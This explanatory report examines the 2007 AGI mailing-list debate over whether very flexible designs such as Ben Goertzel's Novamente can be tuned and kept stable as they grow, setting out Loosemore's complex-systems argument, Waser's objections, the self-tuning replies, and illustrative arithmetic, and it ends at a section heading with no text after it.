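# Can very flexible AGI designs be predicted as they grow? The "needle in a haystack" and "too fragile" objections since 2007

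## The 2007 exchange and the two objections

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system able to learn and solve problems across many domains. In November 2007, members of the AGI mailing list, an email forum, argued about whether anyone can predict how a very flexible AGI design will behave as it grows. The dispute was over Novamente, a design by the researcher Ben Goertzel. Its main critic on the list, Richard Loosemore, thought that designers could not work out the overall behaviour of such a system from its low-level mechanisms. Another member, Mark Waser, tried to restate Loosemore's doubts as two alternatives, that Novamente was either "a needle in an infinite haystack" or "too fragile to succeed". Both worries arise for any system with a large number of adjustable parts.

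### From Hanson's question to Waser's summary

The thread began with a different question, from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had spent ten years as an AI researcher. He was writing for a special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on the "Singularity", which here meant rapid and large social change from AI at or above the human level. He expected slow progress towards explicitly programmed AI. He guessed that whole brain emulation, copying the workings of a brain in software, would succeed first if it became feasible within the next century. He asked the list for the best analyses opposing his view, with arguments that ought to convince a wide academic audience.

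Hanson (2007), in *What best evidence for fast AI?*, explained on 11 November that he had some basis for roughly estimating when emulation would arrive, so estimating when AGI would arrive relative to emulation would also give him a date for AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, had challenged him to name a case in which engineers first reproduced a natural effect by copying the underlying biology without understanding how it produced the effect. Hanson knew of no important case, but he pointed out that people often copy complex devices whose design they do not fully understand. The dispute over Novamente concerned the related question of how much a builder must understand about the way a whole system's behaviour arises from its parts.

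Goertzel had already made the same comparison as Hanson. In a talk published early that year, Goertzel (2007) guessed that the brain route would take until around 2040, whereas methods from computer science might produce a powerful AGI by 2020, or within five years if Novamente got enough funding and everything went right. He called the computer science route riskier, since the designs might fail. Loosemore also told Hanson that human-level AGI might arrive in the coming decade, provided that researchers gave up their usual methods and emulated the human mind at the level of its cognitive processes. He and Goertzel disagreed about whether a design like Novamente could reach human-level AGI at all.

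On 12 November Goertzel wrote that a sufficiently deep discussion might change Loosemore's mind, but that it would take dozens of hours, after a hundred or more hours spent on detailed Novamente materials, so it was unlikely to happen soon. Waser replied, saying that he was putting words into Loosemore's mouth and radically changing them. As he understood it, Loosemore doubted that very flexible Novamente-type systems would be predictable as they grew larger, more than he doubted that such systems were possible. Waser added that there were too few viable parameters and operations for Goertzel to hit by accident, and that the design's flexibility made this worse. Loosemore accepted the point about predictability as true but not precise enough. The two objections are therefore Waser's wording of Loosemore's concern, and Loosemore's own reasons go further.

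### What each of them had seen

Goertzel ran Novamente LLC, the company building the system. He was also director of research at the Singularity Institute and oversaw Biomind, a bioinformatics software firm. In an interview published three weeks before the thread (Nason 2007, *Ben Goertzel*), he said that his team "got the AGI design right" and that he knew of nobody else who had. He had a 350-page manuscript on the design and kept debating whether to publish it. Outsiders had to rely on conference papers, which he said did not describe the design in full.

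Besides those papers, Waser had read a number of Novamente documents under a non-disclosure agreement three years earlier and had looked at some of the source code. He firmly believed that an AGI could be built on the design, but he doubted that it was the quickest path. He judged Novamente to be very good at finding patterns in large amounts of data but not yet ready for anything like reasoning by analogy. He also thought it was so general that it was probably far more complicated than it needed to be.

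Loosemore, who worked between AI and cognitive psychology, had not read the confidential material. When Goertzel pointed this out on the list, Loosemore agreed but said it didn't matter to his argument, because in his view Goertzel was denying that the problem existed, not claiming to have a secret solution to it. Ed Porter, a list member who leaned towards Goertzel's side, had his own ideas for a system roughly like Novamente. He knew Novamente well enough to doubt that an AGI needed one of its main learning components, and he admitted in December that he had little understanding of the dangers that component might bring.

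Loosemore's defence is sound up to a point, because an argument about a whole class of systems does not fail just because the critic has not read the plans for one of them. But the plans could still have shown how much this particular design left open and what constrained it, and Waser was better placed to judge that. No finished Novamente existed to measure. Early in 2007, Goertzel estimated that the implementation was perhaps 40 percent complete, with three people working on it full time. The only practical evidence Waser could cite was some trouble that Goertzel had reported with tuning at Biomind, in which Waser saw "a very faint shadow" of Loosemore's concern.

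### Novamente in outline

A cognitive architecture is the fixed overall design of a mind-like system, meaning its kinds of memory, its learning and reasoning processes, and how they interact. Novamente's architecture centred on a shared store of knowledge, which Goertzel described in *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting* as a network of items called Atoms. An Atom could stand for anything from a single percept to a general concept or a relation between concepts, and most had no English label. An Atom typically carried a truth value, which in its simplest form was two numbers, a strength (a probability) and a weight of evidence. For example, an Atom for the fact that cats are animals might have a strength close to 1 and a lot of evidence, while an Atom for the friendliness of one particular cat might have a strength of 0.7 and very little evidence.

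Probabilistic inference calculated what followed from the existing Atoms in this store and how strongly. A component called MOSES also worked on the store, using evolutionary program learning. It bred candidate programs, kept those that came closest to a specification, and used a statistical model of the successful ones to produce the next generation. Another process, modelled on an economy, selected which Atoms received attention at any moment.

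Goertzel told Nason that each of these algorithms would in principle be enough for a thinking machine, but that on its own each would need exponentially more computing resources as problems became more complex. He proposed having them hand subproblems to one another. MOSES, for instance, would help inference to prune unpromising lines of reasoning. The design's success therefore depended on interaction between its parts. Goertzel thought systems that hook together components from separate research teams were unlikely to succeed, and held that designers must shape the parts in detail so that the whole behaves appropriately. Loosemore doubted that anyone could do that by reasoning from the parts.

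A setting is any quantity or choice that a design leaves open, whether people, learning or another program fixes it. Novamente had many, which would include the rate at which an Atom loses importance and the order in which the processes take their turns. Goertzel attributed the slow pace of implementation partly to the many details that the overall design did not fully specify and that his team had to define and test. A design's flexibility is how many settings and mechanisms it leaves open, and how widely they can vary. Waser called Novamente "almost universally flexible" and thought this was part of both its promise and its trouble.

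The last term, attractor, means a state or pattern of behaviour to which a system returns from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. Goertzel expected Novamente's model of itself to emerge as an attractor of its thinking. Waser suggested that attractors could also constrain many of the system's smaller operations. Unlike Loosemore, he believed that intelligence is stable even though it rests on complex pieces. However, an attractor describes what a running system does under given settings, and it may change or disappear if those settings change.

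### A formal picture of the two objections

Nobody in the thread stated either objection mathematically. The formulation below is this report's own, and its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for Novamente.

Each complete choice of a system's settings is a point in a space with one dimension per setting. The points at which the system behaves intelligently form the workable region. The needle objection concerns how much of the space this region fills. If the share is small enough, neither accident nor ordinary tuning will find it. The fragility objection concerns how far a system that already works is from the region's edge, and whether that edge moves as the system grows.

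The share of designs that work can be tiny even when no single setting is delicate. Suppose a design has n settings and each works over a fraction s of its range, whatever the others are doing. A random draw then works with probability sⁿ. With 100 settings that each tolerate 90% of their range, this is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. With 50 settings that each tolerate half their range, it is 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. In this model, Waser's remark that flexibility compounds the problem has an exact meaning, because each extra setting that has to be right multiplies the share by another number below one. A setting that makes no difference multiplies it by one, so the share can't be estimated from the number of settings alone.

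Treating the settings as independent is an assumption that favors the builder. If the 50 settings are independent, and the builder can tell when one is right while the others are still wrong, then two tries per setting will do on average, or 100 tries instead of 10¹⁵. The arithmetic therefore shows only that the builder is unlikely to succeed "by accident", in Waser's words. The needle objection rules out deliberate tuning only if the builder lacks this feedback, for example because the builder can't tell whether any setting is right until many others are nearly right. Real settings do interact. Sometimes one compensates for an error in another, which makes the workable region larger than the simple product suggests. Sometimes a value that works in one combination fails in the next, and Loosemore had general reasons for expecting interactions that designers cannot foresee.

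In December he also suggested to Porter that a single early commitment, such as attaching a truth value and a reliability number to every fact, might leave no solution to the full AGI problem anywhere in the remaining space. That would be worse than a needle in a haystack, because no adjustment of parameters would help.

How far a working system is from failure is a separate question from what share of the space works. In the 50-setting example, if the workable half of each range is one unbroken stretch, a system at the centre of the workable region can shift every setting by almost a quarter of its range and still work. That region fills only one part in 10¹⁵ of the space, so the system is very hard to find but quite robust. By contrast, if the range of a single setting alternates between working and failing in a thousand equal stripes, half of all values work and one is easy to find, but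 no working value is more than a thousandth of the range from failure.

One connection between the two objections is that when there are many settings, most of the workable region lies close to its edge. In the 100-setting example, if each setting fails at both ends of its range, about nine in ten workable points have at least one setting within 1% of its range from failure. A builder who finds this region by luck has therefore probably landed near the edge and needs a way to move inwards.

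Growth can then move the boundary of the settings that work. A system with more knowledge, more parts or longer chains of inference may need different settings from those that worked when it was small, so it can stop working even if its settings stay the same. Adding parts also reduces the share of settings that work. If a part has ten settings, each with 90% tolerance, about one random draw in three works. For ten such parts together, the odds are back to one in 38,000. Waser made a similar point when he said that pieces of Novamente did well in friendly conditions but that connecting them all in a wild environment was a different matter.

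More computing power would not necessarily help. Loosemore distinguished between an algorithm that needs too much computation, but might work on a powerful enough machine, and one that will not work at any scale and may even get worse as its builders scale it up.

### Four points of disagreement

The parties divide over four questions:

1. How large is the workable region? Loosemore expected designers who started from Novamente's assumptions to miss it, or to find that it did not exist. Goertzel thought that he already had the right design.
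2. Can constraints hold a growing system inside the region? Waser believed that they could if the designers set out to build them in, and suspected that Goertzel would not accept the loss of freedom.
3. Can a system tune itself? Porter expected learned experience to do much of the steering. Loosemore agreed that a system which builds its own mechanisms can take over some of the fitting of parameters, but he thought that its designers would still have to search among possible mechanisms by experiment.
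4. Do small versions predict large ones? Porter wanted to try such architectures in larger and larger projects and learn from what went wrong. Loosemore warned that the trouble might not show in small systems at all.

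## The case that a working design will not be found by tuning

Loosemore's reasons for doubting Novamente predate the 2007 thread and apply to many other designs. His "complex systems problem" is the risk that nobody can derive an AGI's overall behaviour from its low-level mechanisms, and so nobody can design one by reasoning from them. If he was right, tuning could fail because the design lacks a mechanism it needs, as well as because the target is small. Adjusting values cannot supply that mechanism, and the builders may have no way of telling which one is missing.

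### From local rules to global behaviour

Loosemore later told a critic online that he had set out the argument in two published papers. The earlier one, "Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology", appeared in 2007 in *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, a volume that Goertzel co-edited. In it, Loosemore observed that a complex system as a whole can show regularities that nobody can derive from the rules its parts follow, which he called the global-local disconnect. He argued that intelligent systems probably have to contain some complexity of this kind. If they do, designers cannot work back from the behaviour they want to the mechanisms that would produce it, and will have to discover by experiment how the two are related.

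Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, described what happens when someone connects many simple elements that adapt and exchange messages. The result is usually chaos, though sometimes the system locks into one state. A smaller group of systems shows ordered behaviour that seemingly cannot be derived from the local rules, and he kept the word "complex" for those. A system can be complicated without being complex in this sense. An airliner is complicated, for example, but its engineers can calculate how it will fly. Loosemore also distinguished complex systems from chaotic ones. When a correspondent on the SL4 mailing list called his subject chaos theory, he replied in a post, *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, that the two fields are related but chaos theory has no relevance to AI.

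Loosemore expected intelligence to belong in that group because of its mechanisms. He claimed that the systems people call complex have "tangled and nonlinear" parts, which depend on one another in ways that yield no equations a mathematician would hope to solve. He admitted that he could not define this precisely and that no fixed list of features always produces complexity. But he thought that every proposal for an intelligent system tended to include such parts, especially once its designers added the system's learning and development processes. Loosemore said that Goertzel and most other AGI researchers were happy to agree. The two men therefore disagreed less about whether Novamente would contain complexity than about what that complexity implied.

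Some specialists define complexity without the disconnect. The online notebook *Complexity (and/or "Complex Systems")* (1997, last updated 2025) describes complex processes as nonlinear, with many strongly interacting components and no adequate description in a few variables. Understanding them takes a lot of information, but someone who gathered it could still understand such a system. Loosemore therefore needed the stronger claim that no derivation exists, or none that a designer could use.

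### Conway's Game of Life

His simplest example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It runs on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, with eight neighbours. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three survives, and every other cell dies or stays dead (Bostrom 2011, *The Game of Life*).

These rules involve no chance, yet their results are hard to foresee. For example, of four starting patterns with five live cells each, one dies out in three steps, another settles after five steps into a motionless shape called a loaf, a third turns into four blinking bars after six, and the last keeps changing for far longer. Other patterns travel, such as the glider, which moves diagonally across the grid although the rules contain nothing about movement. In 2006 Loosemore claimed that nobody would ever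 find a set of equations that derives descriptions of all such regular forms from the rules.

In an October message to the AGI list, Loosemore (2007) said that, beyond prediction, the main question was whether Conway could have written down the patterns he wanted and then found rules to generate them. He contrasted this with the work of Newton, who knew that the planets' orbits were ellipses, looked for a compact law behind them, and proved that an inverse-square law of gravitation produces ellipses. Loosemore thought Newton could guess the law only because the connection between law and orbit was short. If the orbits had been odd shapes that arose from exchanges among five million species of particle and that only simulation could reveal, Newton would never have had a hypothesis to test.

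Another list member objected that people can explain the patterns in Life by running many simulations and searching the results. Loosemore replied that this stretches the word "explain" and doesn't help a designer. A simulation shows what a proposed rule does, but not which rule to propose.

Machines that people have since built in Life are evidence against part of this argument. Wolfram, in *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century*, describes the engineering of Life patterns as a mixture of human effort and fairly automated search, directed at goals people already had in mind. *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* shows a logic gate made of Life patterns, and a whole computer that adds integers. The builders kept Conway's rules and chose the starting patterns, whereas Loosemore had asked about choosing the rules. Even so, they got behaviour they had specified in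 advance from a system that has no general predictive formula. They did this by finding some reliable components and arranging them to interact only in known ways. The surroundings must be tightly controlled, because a stray pattern drifting in can wreck such a machine.

Some work also addresses his actual question. Life is a cellular automaton, a type of grid system. In the comments on *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, readers discussed cellular automata whose rules someone had fitted to produce a chosen picture, such as a lizard. One reader thought the file of rules might be larger than the picture. If so, a designer can sometimes work back from a pattern to a rule without the short connection that Newton had, but the rule will be long and nobody would have thought to write it by hand.

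### What "I like cats" at 0.75 would mean

In a reply to Waser in November 2007, Loosemore applied the argument to Novamente's ingredients. He asked the list to imagine a system that stores the fact "I like cats" with a truth value of 0.75. He knew this simplified Novamente, whose Atoms also carried a weight of evidence, but he did not expect the simplification to affect his argument.

The number could mean that the speaker likes cats 75% of the time, likes 75% of all cats, or likes every cat three-quarters as much as his own family. A human reader can pick whichever meaning suits the context. An AGI working alone has no such reader, so it must itself form and interpret the link between its stored facts and the world, which researchers call the problem of grounding. Loosemore argued that designers cannot trust a mechanism to produce sensible numbers until they have decided exactly what the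 numbers mean. If they leave the meaning open, people are still supplying it from outside, and the system's numbers remain ungrounded.

Loosemore expected researchers to respond by refining the notation. They would replace the single number with a range, add a logic of time, and then attach further qualifiers. In his example, "I like cats" ends up with a general likelihood of 0.75 give or take 0.05, a variability with mood of 0.10, a stability over time of 0.99, and a count of five special circumstances. Each qualifier removes some ambiguity, but the purpose of the numbers was to let the system combine facts. For example, the system might also hold an equally elaborate entry for "I am allergic to cats" and have to work out whether it wants a particular cat to jump onto its lap. Loosemore doubted that any calculus could combine the two entries and keep the result meaningful over long chains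 of inference. He thought that nobody knew whether the refining would ever end, and that researchers continued out of "pure hope".

He predicted that at some stage they would stop asking whether the combined values still meant anything. The system would still work with few facts, but with many, or after running by itself for a long time, it would stop producing coherent knowledge. Waser had spoken of such systems crashing and burning instantaneously, whereas Loosemore expected "a slowish crash". In 2006 he had compared the fault to tiling a gently curved surface as though it were flat. The tiles seem to fit in any small patch, and the misfit appears only as the tiled area grows.

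Loosemore gave no figures, but simple arithmetic shows how a fault of this kind could go unnoticed in a small demonstration. Suppose that each inference preserves the meaning of its inputs with probability 0.99, that the errors are independent, and that nothing corrects them. A chain of ten inferences is then sound about 90% of the time, a chain of 100 about 37% of the time, and a chain of 500 less than 1% of the time. The assumption that nothing corrects the errors is doubtful, because a system that keeps comparing its conclusions with what it observes can throw out many of the bad ones before they spread. Loosemore asked whether anyone could be "absolutely sure" that accuracy would survive, a standard that most working machines do not meet. His example counts most against a design that depends on long chains of inference with little checking.

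He blamed the whole difficulty on the wish for interpretable numbers. Requiring them is a design constraint, a restriction that rules out some of a system's possible behaviour. Researchers who accept it search only among mechanisms that keep the numbers interpretable. Later they compromise, for instance by letting the system cut short its exploration of possible inferences, and they can't predict the consequences. By then they have a complex system without admitting it, and they keep adjusting the design even though there may be no working design similar to it.

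His alternative was to let the system build its own representations and use any numbers, without anyone trying to interpret them. If asked whether it liked cats, such a system would assemble a large temporary structure from everything relevant, rather than look up a stored value, and the answer would come from the interaction of the parts. It might mark 75 out of 100 on a questionnaire, and would probably mark something else the next time.

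Waser's summary leaves out a disagreement between him and Loosemore about Novamente's flexibility. Waser had said that this flexibility made the search problem worse. Loosemore agreed that Waser's account was true, though imprecise, but in the same message he complained that Novamente was not flexible enough to throw out its meaningful parameters. Both can be right, because Waser was thinking of everything the design left open and Loosemore of a commitment it kept fixed. Waser would have added constraints to keep the system stable, whereas Loosemore would have removed one that Goertzel relied on. That brought Loosemore closer to the builders of neural networks, whose learned weights have no individually assigned meaning.

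### The concept-builder units

In 2008 Loosemore gave the list a made-up example to show how complexity could defeat a builder who had got almost everything right. In the example, evolution made minds out of "concept-builder" units, each of which seems to represent something like a chair or desperation. The units compete constantly. Most are inactive at any moment, some create new units, and some come to respond almost entirely to what a small cluster of others is doing. Anyone looking inside would still notice a good deal of order, such as two existing concepts appearing to combine into a new one. An engineer might conclude that the mind works because of this order and that the competition is unnecessary, and so build a tidy version in which every unit has a precise meaning and new units form in a precise way.

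In Loosemore's story, the tidy version fails because the original worked only through the balance among the fighting units. He wrote that the system might be 99% understandable, with 1% made up of mechanisms that appear to serve no purpose, and that its intelligence could still "drop like a stone" if some of those mechanisms were missing.

Loosemore argued that someone who built the 99% and then looked for the rest would have nothing to guide the search, because what the missing mechanisms had to do for the system would have no relationship to what they looked like. The builder could do no better than try every possible mechanism in turn, and there might be none that could rescue that particular tidy version. He placed Goertzel among the researchers who build a rationalised design and then search for what it lacks, and Yudkowsky among those who build one and hope that it lacks nothing.

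This is a stronger claim than Waser's needle in a haystack, because tuning only adjusts one design and the missing ingredient in this example is outside that design. However, the conclusion depends heavily on the phrase "no relationship at all". Evolution kept small changes that helped rather than searching exhaustively, so at least one route to human intelligence had useful intermediate stages. That does not prove that any such route starts from an engineer's tidy design, and Loosemore's worry was about starting there. But whether partial improvements show up depends on the starting design, and builders can investigate this for each one, whereas the example assumes that they do not.

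Some readers thought this was the familiar problem that the computation needed explodes as problems grow. Loosemore told one of them, Mike Tintner, that this was a separate issue, because a bigger computer can't fix an algorithm that needs subtle changes its designers have no reason to think of. Computing power does matter at the design stage, though. Loosemore estimated that searching the catalogue could take a planet-sized computer as long as evolution took, and that even a billionth of that effort would take forever.

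### Staying close to the human mind

His remedy was to start from human cognition, the one design known to work. Evolution had already explored the space of possible minds, so a builder who stayed as close as possible to the human design would have far fewer possibilities to try. Adjusting parameters would then be useful for closing the small gap that remained.

He told Porter that he also separated decisions about the general framework from decisions about implementation, kept the framework simple, and put off the implementation decisions for as long as he could. This follows from his worry that an early choice, such as the format of truth values, can rule out every workable system. Later results may give no sign of which choice caused the trouble.

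The other half of the remedy was systematic experiment, which the 2007 paper calls "theoretical psychology". Researchers would build many systems with different local mechanisms and record how each mechanism affected the behaviour of the whole system, instead of spending years on a single design. Loosemore claimed that the few earlier attempts at something similar had quickly produced impressive results.

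Loosemore (2013), in *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto*, extended this to the study of the human mind. He argued that if psychologists look for the best model of each part of cognition separately, their models will never converge on a unified theory. He proposed replacing single models with "generators", each with parameters that yield a large set of models. Researchers would organise the generators within a framework that serves as a prototype of a unified theory, then look for models that satisfy one another's constraints. The framework he described was a generalised form of connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple connected units. He thought the method would need a new class of software tools.

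Loosemore's remedy of staying close to the human mind works only if the copy includes the parts that nobody understands. If the indispensable 1% appears to serve no purpose, as in his own example, a psychologist could easily leave it out of a model of human cognition, just as the engineer did. John Rose, the list member to whom Loosemore had addressed the concept-builder story, observed that a monkey's brain is already close to ours and doubted that getting close would be enough. This objection applies less to whole brain emulation, Hanson's preferred route, because it copies the machinery without anyone first having to decide which parts matter. But emulation would also lose much of the simplicity that Loosemore hoped to gain by working at the level of cognition.

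### Demski's reply

Abram Demski, an AI blogger, discussed the 2007 paper in March 2008. He accepted that some systems have global properties that nobody can derive. He distinguished mathematical truths that no formal proof can reach from what Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility, where running the system gives the answer but there is no shortcut. Demski thought irreducibility was the one that mattered for AI, and he found it less alarming.

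Demski's example was a planning program that searches through a great many possible plans. Its designer can't say in advance which plan it will choose, and wouldn't need the program if they could. Even a perfectly logical design therefore has a gap between its rules and its results, so the gap is no argument against designing logically. Demski did concede to Loosemore that on hard problems a program cannot search everything and must approximate, and that good approximations often do not follow from the statement of the problem. Because AGI would need approximation at every step, he allowed that its designers might have to rely more on experiment than on proof.

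A less patient commenter on the post wrote that computer scientists had known since Turing that no general method predicts what programs will do, yet programmers still write programs that work. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from the lack of a general method that every particular design will fail. Loosemore replied that his claim was empirical. Systems with tangled, nonlinear parts regularly turn out to have global behaviour that nobody can analyse, he argued, and intelligent systems have such parts. He said he had never argued from the lack of a general method, the difficulty of planning or limits on proof.

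Loosemore then asked why AI researchers start with a design that works in narrow circumstances and tweak it to handle harder ones, when everything known about other complex systems suggested that this would fail. Demski's planning program doesn't settle that question. Its designer can't foresee which plan it will choose but knows it will pick the best of those it has examined. Loosemore doubted that an AGI's designers would know even that much about the property they cared about most. But his claim about complex systems was empirical and therefore open to counterexamples, and Porter looked for some a month later.

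### Porter's counterexamples

In April 2008 Loosemore wrote on his own blog that four characteristics of a system's components were enough to make it impossible to understand. The components have memory, so their past behaviour affects what they do now. They develop, changing their character over time. They have individual identities, so an interaction depends on which components take part as well as on their type. Their behaviour is also deeply nonlinear. He claimed that no one understood any natural or engineered system with all four characteristics, and that no engineer had ever tried to make such a system conform to an overall behaviour chosen in advance.

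Porter, who called these the "four features of design doom", thought the claim provably false. He admitted that he could not name a clear counterexample offhand and asked the list for help. His own guesses included SOAR, LIDA and MicroPSI, three cognitive architectures that, as he understood it, worked roughly as intended after a fair amount of experimentation. Later that year he reported that several people had sent him examples. He added Google's computing infrastructure, which in his view had all four features in large amounts and still generally worked as designed. By Porter's account, Loosemore then narrowed his claim to say that the four features prevent the design of a powerful AGI, but did not say at what scale they become a problem.

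Porter was angry, and much of his message is about Loosemore's ego, but his logical point is sound. One clear counterexample refutes a claim that no system of a certain kind can be designed, and software that remembers, adapts, tracks individuals and makes threshold decisions is ordinary. The narrower claim that remained is harder to refute because it rules out much less. Since it had no stated scale, Loosemore could dismiss any working system as too small or not intelligent enough.

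The examples do not show that Novamente would have worked, either. Porter agreed that it would rely much more on self-organisation, including in the behaviours that control the system itself, and that this could be a very significant problem. He pointed out that the human brain keeps such processes under reasonable control. That is evidence that control is possible, though Loosemore could reply that it is also a reason to copy the brain's method. Porter conceded some of what Loosemore wanted by allowing for "a fair amount of experimentation". They still disagreed over how broad the experiments had to be, since adjusting one architecture until it works is a much smaller task than comparing many possible mechanisms.

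### Whether anyone can test the argument

Loosemore presented his case as an argument about risk, without claiming that intelligent systems are definitely complex or that complexity would definitely be catastrophic. In 2008 he wrote that nobody would ever be able to determine the exact risk and that builders would have to choose without knowing it. He concluded that the danger was high enough to assume the worst.

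A serious danger is not enough to justify that conclusion, because his own route could also fail. Suppose a human-like design has a 20% chance of success whether or not the complex systems problem is real, and a conventional design has a 40% chance if the problem is not real and none if it is. The human-like design is then the better bet only if the problem is more than 50% likely to be real. Different chances of success would move that threshold but not remove it. Someone who says that nobody can measure the risk exactly still has to give a reason for placing it above the threshold.

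Besides the general record of complex systems, Loosemore cited the history of AI. He said that fifty years of promising starts that never grew into general intelligence were exactly what he would expect if the complex systems problem was real. But the same record would be expected if intelligence was simply difficult, or if computers were too slow. If, for example, the complex systems problem makes such a record 95% likely and ordinary difficulty makes it 80% likely, someone who began with even odds between the two explanations should move only to about 54% in favour of Loosemore's. He told Demski that researchers would never see clear evidence of the problem, because they could always blame a failure on not having done enough work. Because that other explanation is always available, Loosemore cannot count each failure as support for his own.

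Success would be more informative. In 2006 he challenged builders who relied on logical or probabilistic mechanisms to produce a working system that learned new and increasingly abstract concepts from a rich environment, without any component liable to make it complex. Such a system would have counted heavily against him, and he wrote at the time that the problem "might not be the case". Experimenters can also test parts of the argument separately, by removing an apparently pointless mechanism to see whether ability collapses, or by enlarging a system to see whether its knowledge stops making sense. A system that reached general intelligence with uninterpretable parameters, but without imitating human cognition, would support his advice to stop insisting on meaningful parameters and undermine his belief that only the human design makes the search feasible.

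## The case that constraints, attractors and self-tuning keep a flexible design stable

Anyone who raises the needle or the fragility objection assumes that nothing in the system pushes it towards settings that work. Several people in the 2007 dispute thought that something does, but disagreed about what. Waser relied on constraints that designers build in, Goertzel on a system that adjusts itself, and Porter on guidance from experience. Goertzel had also argued in the 1990s that the parts of a mind settle into stable patterns by themselves, and Loosemore later defended a version of that idea. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

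### Constraints that the designers build in

Waser thought that limits on how the pieces of an intelligence interact keep the whole stable, so complex pieces do not make intelligence itself complex. Designers would have to build these limits in deliberately, and he suspected that Goertzel would not see the point of them. Waser favored a middle course, warning that too much flexibility is as deadly as too much structure.

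A simple model shows why limits on interaction could matter. Suppose a disturbance in any part of a system spreads at each step to ten other parts, each of which picks up 8% of it, and the effects always add up. The total disturbance shrinks to 80% of its size at each step, leaving about 11% after ten steps. If each part picks up 12% instead, the disturbance grows by 20% a step and is six times as large after ten. Growth of the system can also make it unstable, even if no single connection gets stronger. If each part comes to have twenty neighbours instead of ten, still at 8% each, the disturbance grows by 60% a step. A rule that kept the total share each part passes on below 100% would prevent this.

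Waser did not list the constraints he wanted, but he said that he kept pressing Goertzel about scalability and modularity. He doubted that Goertzel knew how fast the computation needed for many operations would grow with the system's size. Modularity means dividing a system into units that communicate only through a few fixed channels. If 100 parts can all affect one another, there are 9,900 possible influences. If they are grouped into ten units of ten, with one channel in each direction between any two units, there are 990. However, Novamente depended on its processes handing subproblems to one another, so limiting that traffic would also limit the help that, for example, inference could get from MOSES. Without knowing the constraints, nobody could say whether the design would have kept enough of its power.

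Waser and Loosemore could both have been right, because a mind, like a glider crossing an empty grid in the Game of Life, might be very stable even if nobody could have worked out its behaviour from its parts. Waser's claim therefore addresses the fragility objection but does little against the needle objection. A system that does nothing is also stable, so someone still has to find constraints that make a system intelligent as well as stable.

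### Goertzel's answer that the system can tune itself

In December 2007, Goertzel agreed with Loosemore that AGI systems contain a lot of complexity, and that this is likely to make tuning all their parameters from outside intractable. But he held that self-tuning, in which a system adjusts its own settings, is part of the key to intelligence, and that an AGI built the right way could manage its own complexity. James Ratcliff, another list member, took Goertzel's side in the exchange. Goertzel had already said of Webmind, an earlier system, that a complex mind needs continual changes to its internal parameters and must make some of them intelligently.

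He recognized that a component that tunes a complex one must presumably be complex too, and would then need its own tuner. He answered that tuning a component of a given complexity takes a component of complexity "a bit less", so the complexity required falls at each level.

The result depends largely on how much simpler each tuner is than the component it tunes. The number of settings can serve as a rough measure of complexity. If a component has 1,000 settings and each tuner has 10% fewer than the component it tunes, it takes 44 levels of tuners to reach ten or fewer settings, which people could plausibly set by hand. Those tuners add nearly 9,000 settings, for a total of about 9,900. If each tuner instead has a tenth as many settings as the component it tunes, two levels are enough, with 100 settings and then ten, and the total is 1,110. When each tuner has a fraction r of the settings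 of the component it tunes, the total approaches the original number divided by 1 − r as levels are added.

A long chain also has more places to fail. If each level works with probability 0.95, independently of the others, two levels both work about 90% of the time, but all 44 work only about 10% of the time. The time needed is a worse problem, because a tuner has to measure how a component behaves after an adjustment to determine whether it helped. Suppose each adjustment requires measurements from ten runs, and every tuner waits for the one it tunes. One adjustment at the top of a two-level chain then takes 100 runs of the original component, and one at the top of a 44-level chain takes 10⁴⁴. The tuners could all work at once, but each would then be adjusting something that kept changing.

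The argument therefore depends on tuners that are much simpler than what they tune. Ordinary engineering has many of these. A thermostat, for example, has one setting and can regulate a building even if nobody has modelled how heat flows through it. This works because temperature is the only measurement it needs and more heating reliably makes the building warmer. An AGI's tuner would need an equally informative measure of success and equally dependable adjustments, and Goertzel identified neither in his message.

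Goertzel claimed that Novamente relied in many ways on the same logic as a chain of tuners, not that it literally was one. He accepted that a simpler system cannot tune every more complex one, but he thought that an AGI could consist of components that can be tuned this way, and that this was "pretty much the ONLY way to do it". He called his argument "conceptual only", since he had not formally defined complexity and had no time to go into the mathematics in an email. Loosemore had complained, fairly, that Goertzel answered him with nothing but intuition. Goertzel replied, also fairly, that Loosemore's argument depended on intuitions too and that Loosemore had no proof that self-tuning was impossible.

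### Why tuning might not reach the fault

Loosemore replied by asking the list to imagine two designs. The first stores truth values for statements such as "I like cats", and these values make it fail as it scales up. The second design works and is the kind he preferred, with numbers that nobody interprets. It calculates a truth value only when it needs one, from a group of connected symbols. Loosemore asked how tuning its parameters could ever lead the first system to abandon its truth values and rebuild itself as the second. He concluded that AGI designs would have to be flexible "at the design level".

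This shows a real limit on tuning, but it doesn't show that truth values are faulty, which Loosemore had assumed. The limit also depends on what the builders have made adjustable. If a system could judge a statement either by its stored value or by consulting everything connected with it, and had a setting for how much each method counts, ordinary tuning could reduce the influence of the stored value to zero. But the builders would have had to include the second method from the start, so they would already have needed some reason to suspect that the first might fail.

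Ratcliff answered that any AGI, including both of Loosemore's designs, will have a complexity problem. Each design would have to revise its beliefs after learning, for example, that the speaker did not like a particular cat called Ganji. The second would still have to work out temporary truth values, so it would need some form of parameter tuning. He added that neither symbolic systems nor neural networks had been shown to scale up to an AGI or to fail. That was a reasonable summary in 2007, and it meant that experience did not support Loosemore's preference for the second design.

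Ratcliff also suggested that a measure of success could come from people. They would correct the AGI in ordinary language, for instance by telling it not to touch something because of the bad effects, and the system would make all the internal changes itself. Human judgement would then serve the same purpose as the thermometer in the thermostat. However, people can only correct faults they notice, and Loosemore expected the trouble to build up gradually over long periods when the system ran by itself. Ratcliff wanted to be able to ask a system for the reasoning behind any thought, which would help with this. He believed either design could provide it, although the answer might be very long.

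### Porter's guiding hands

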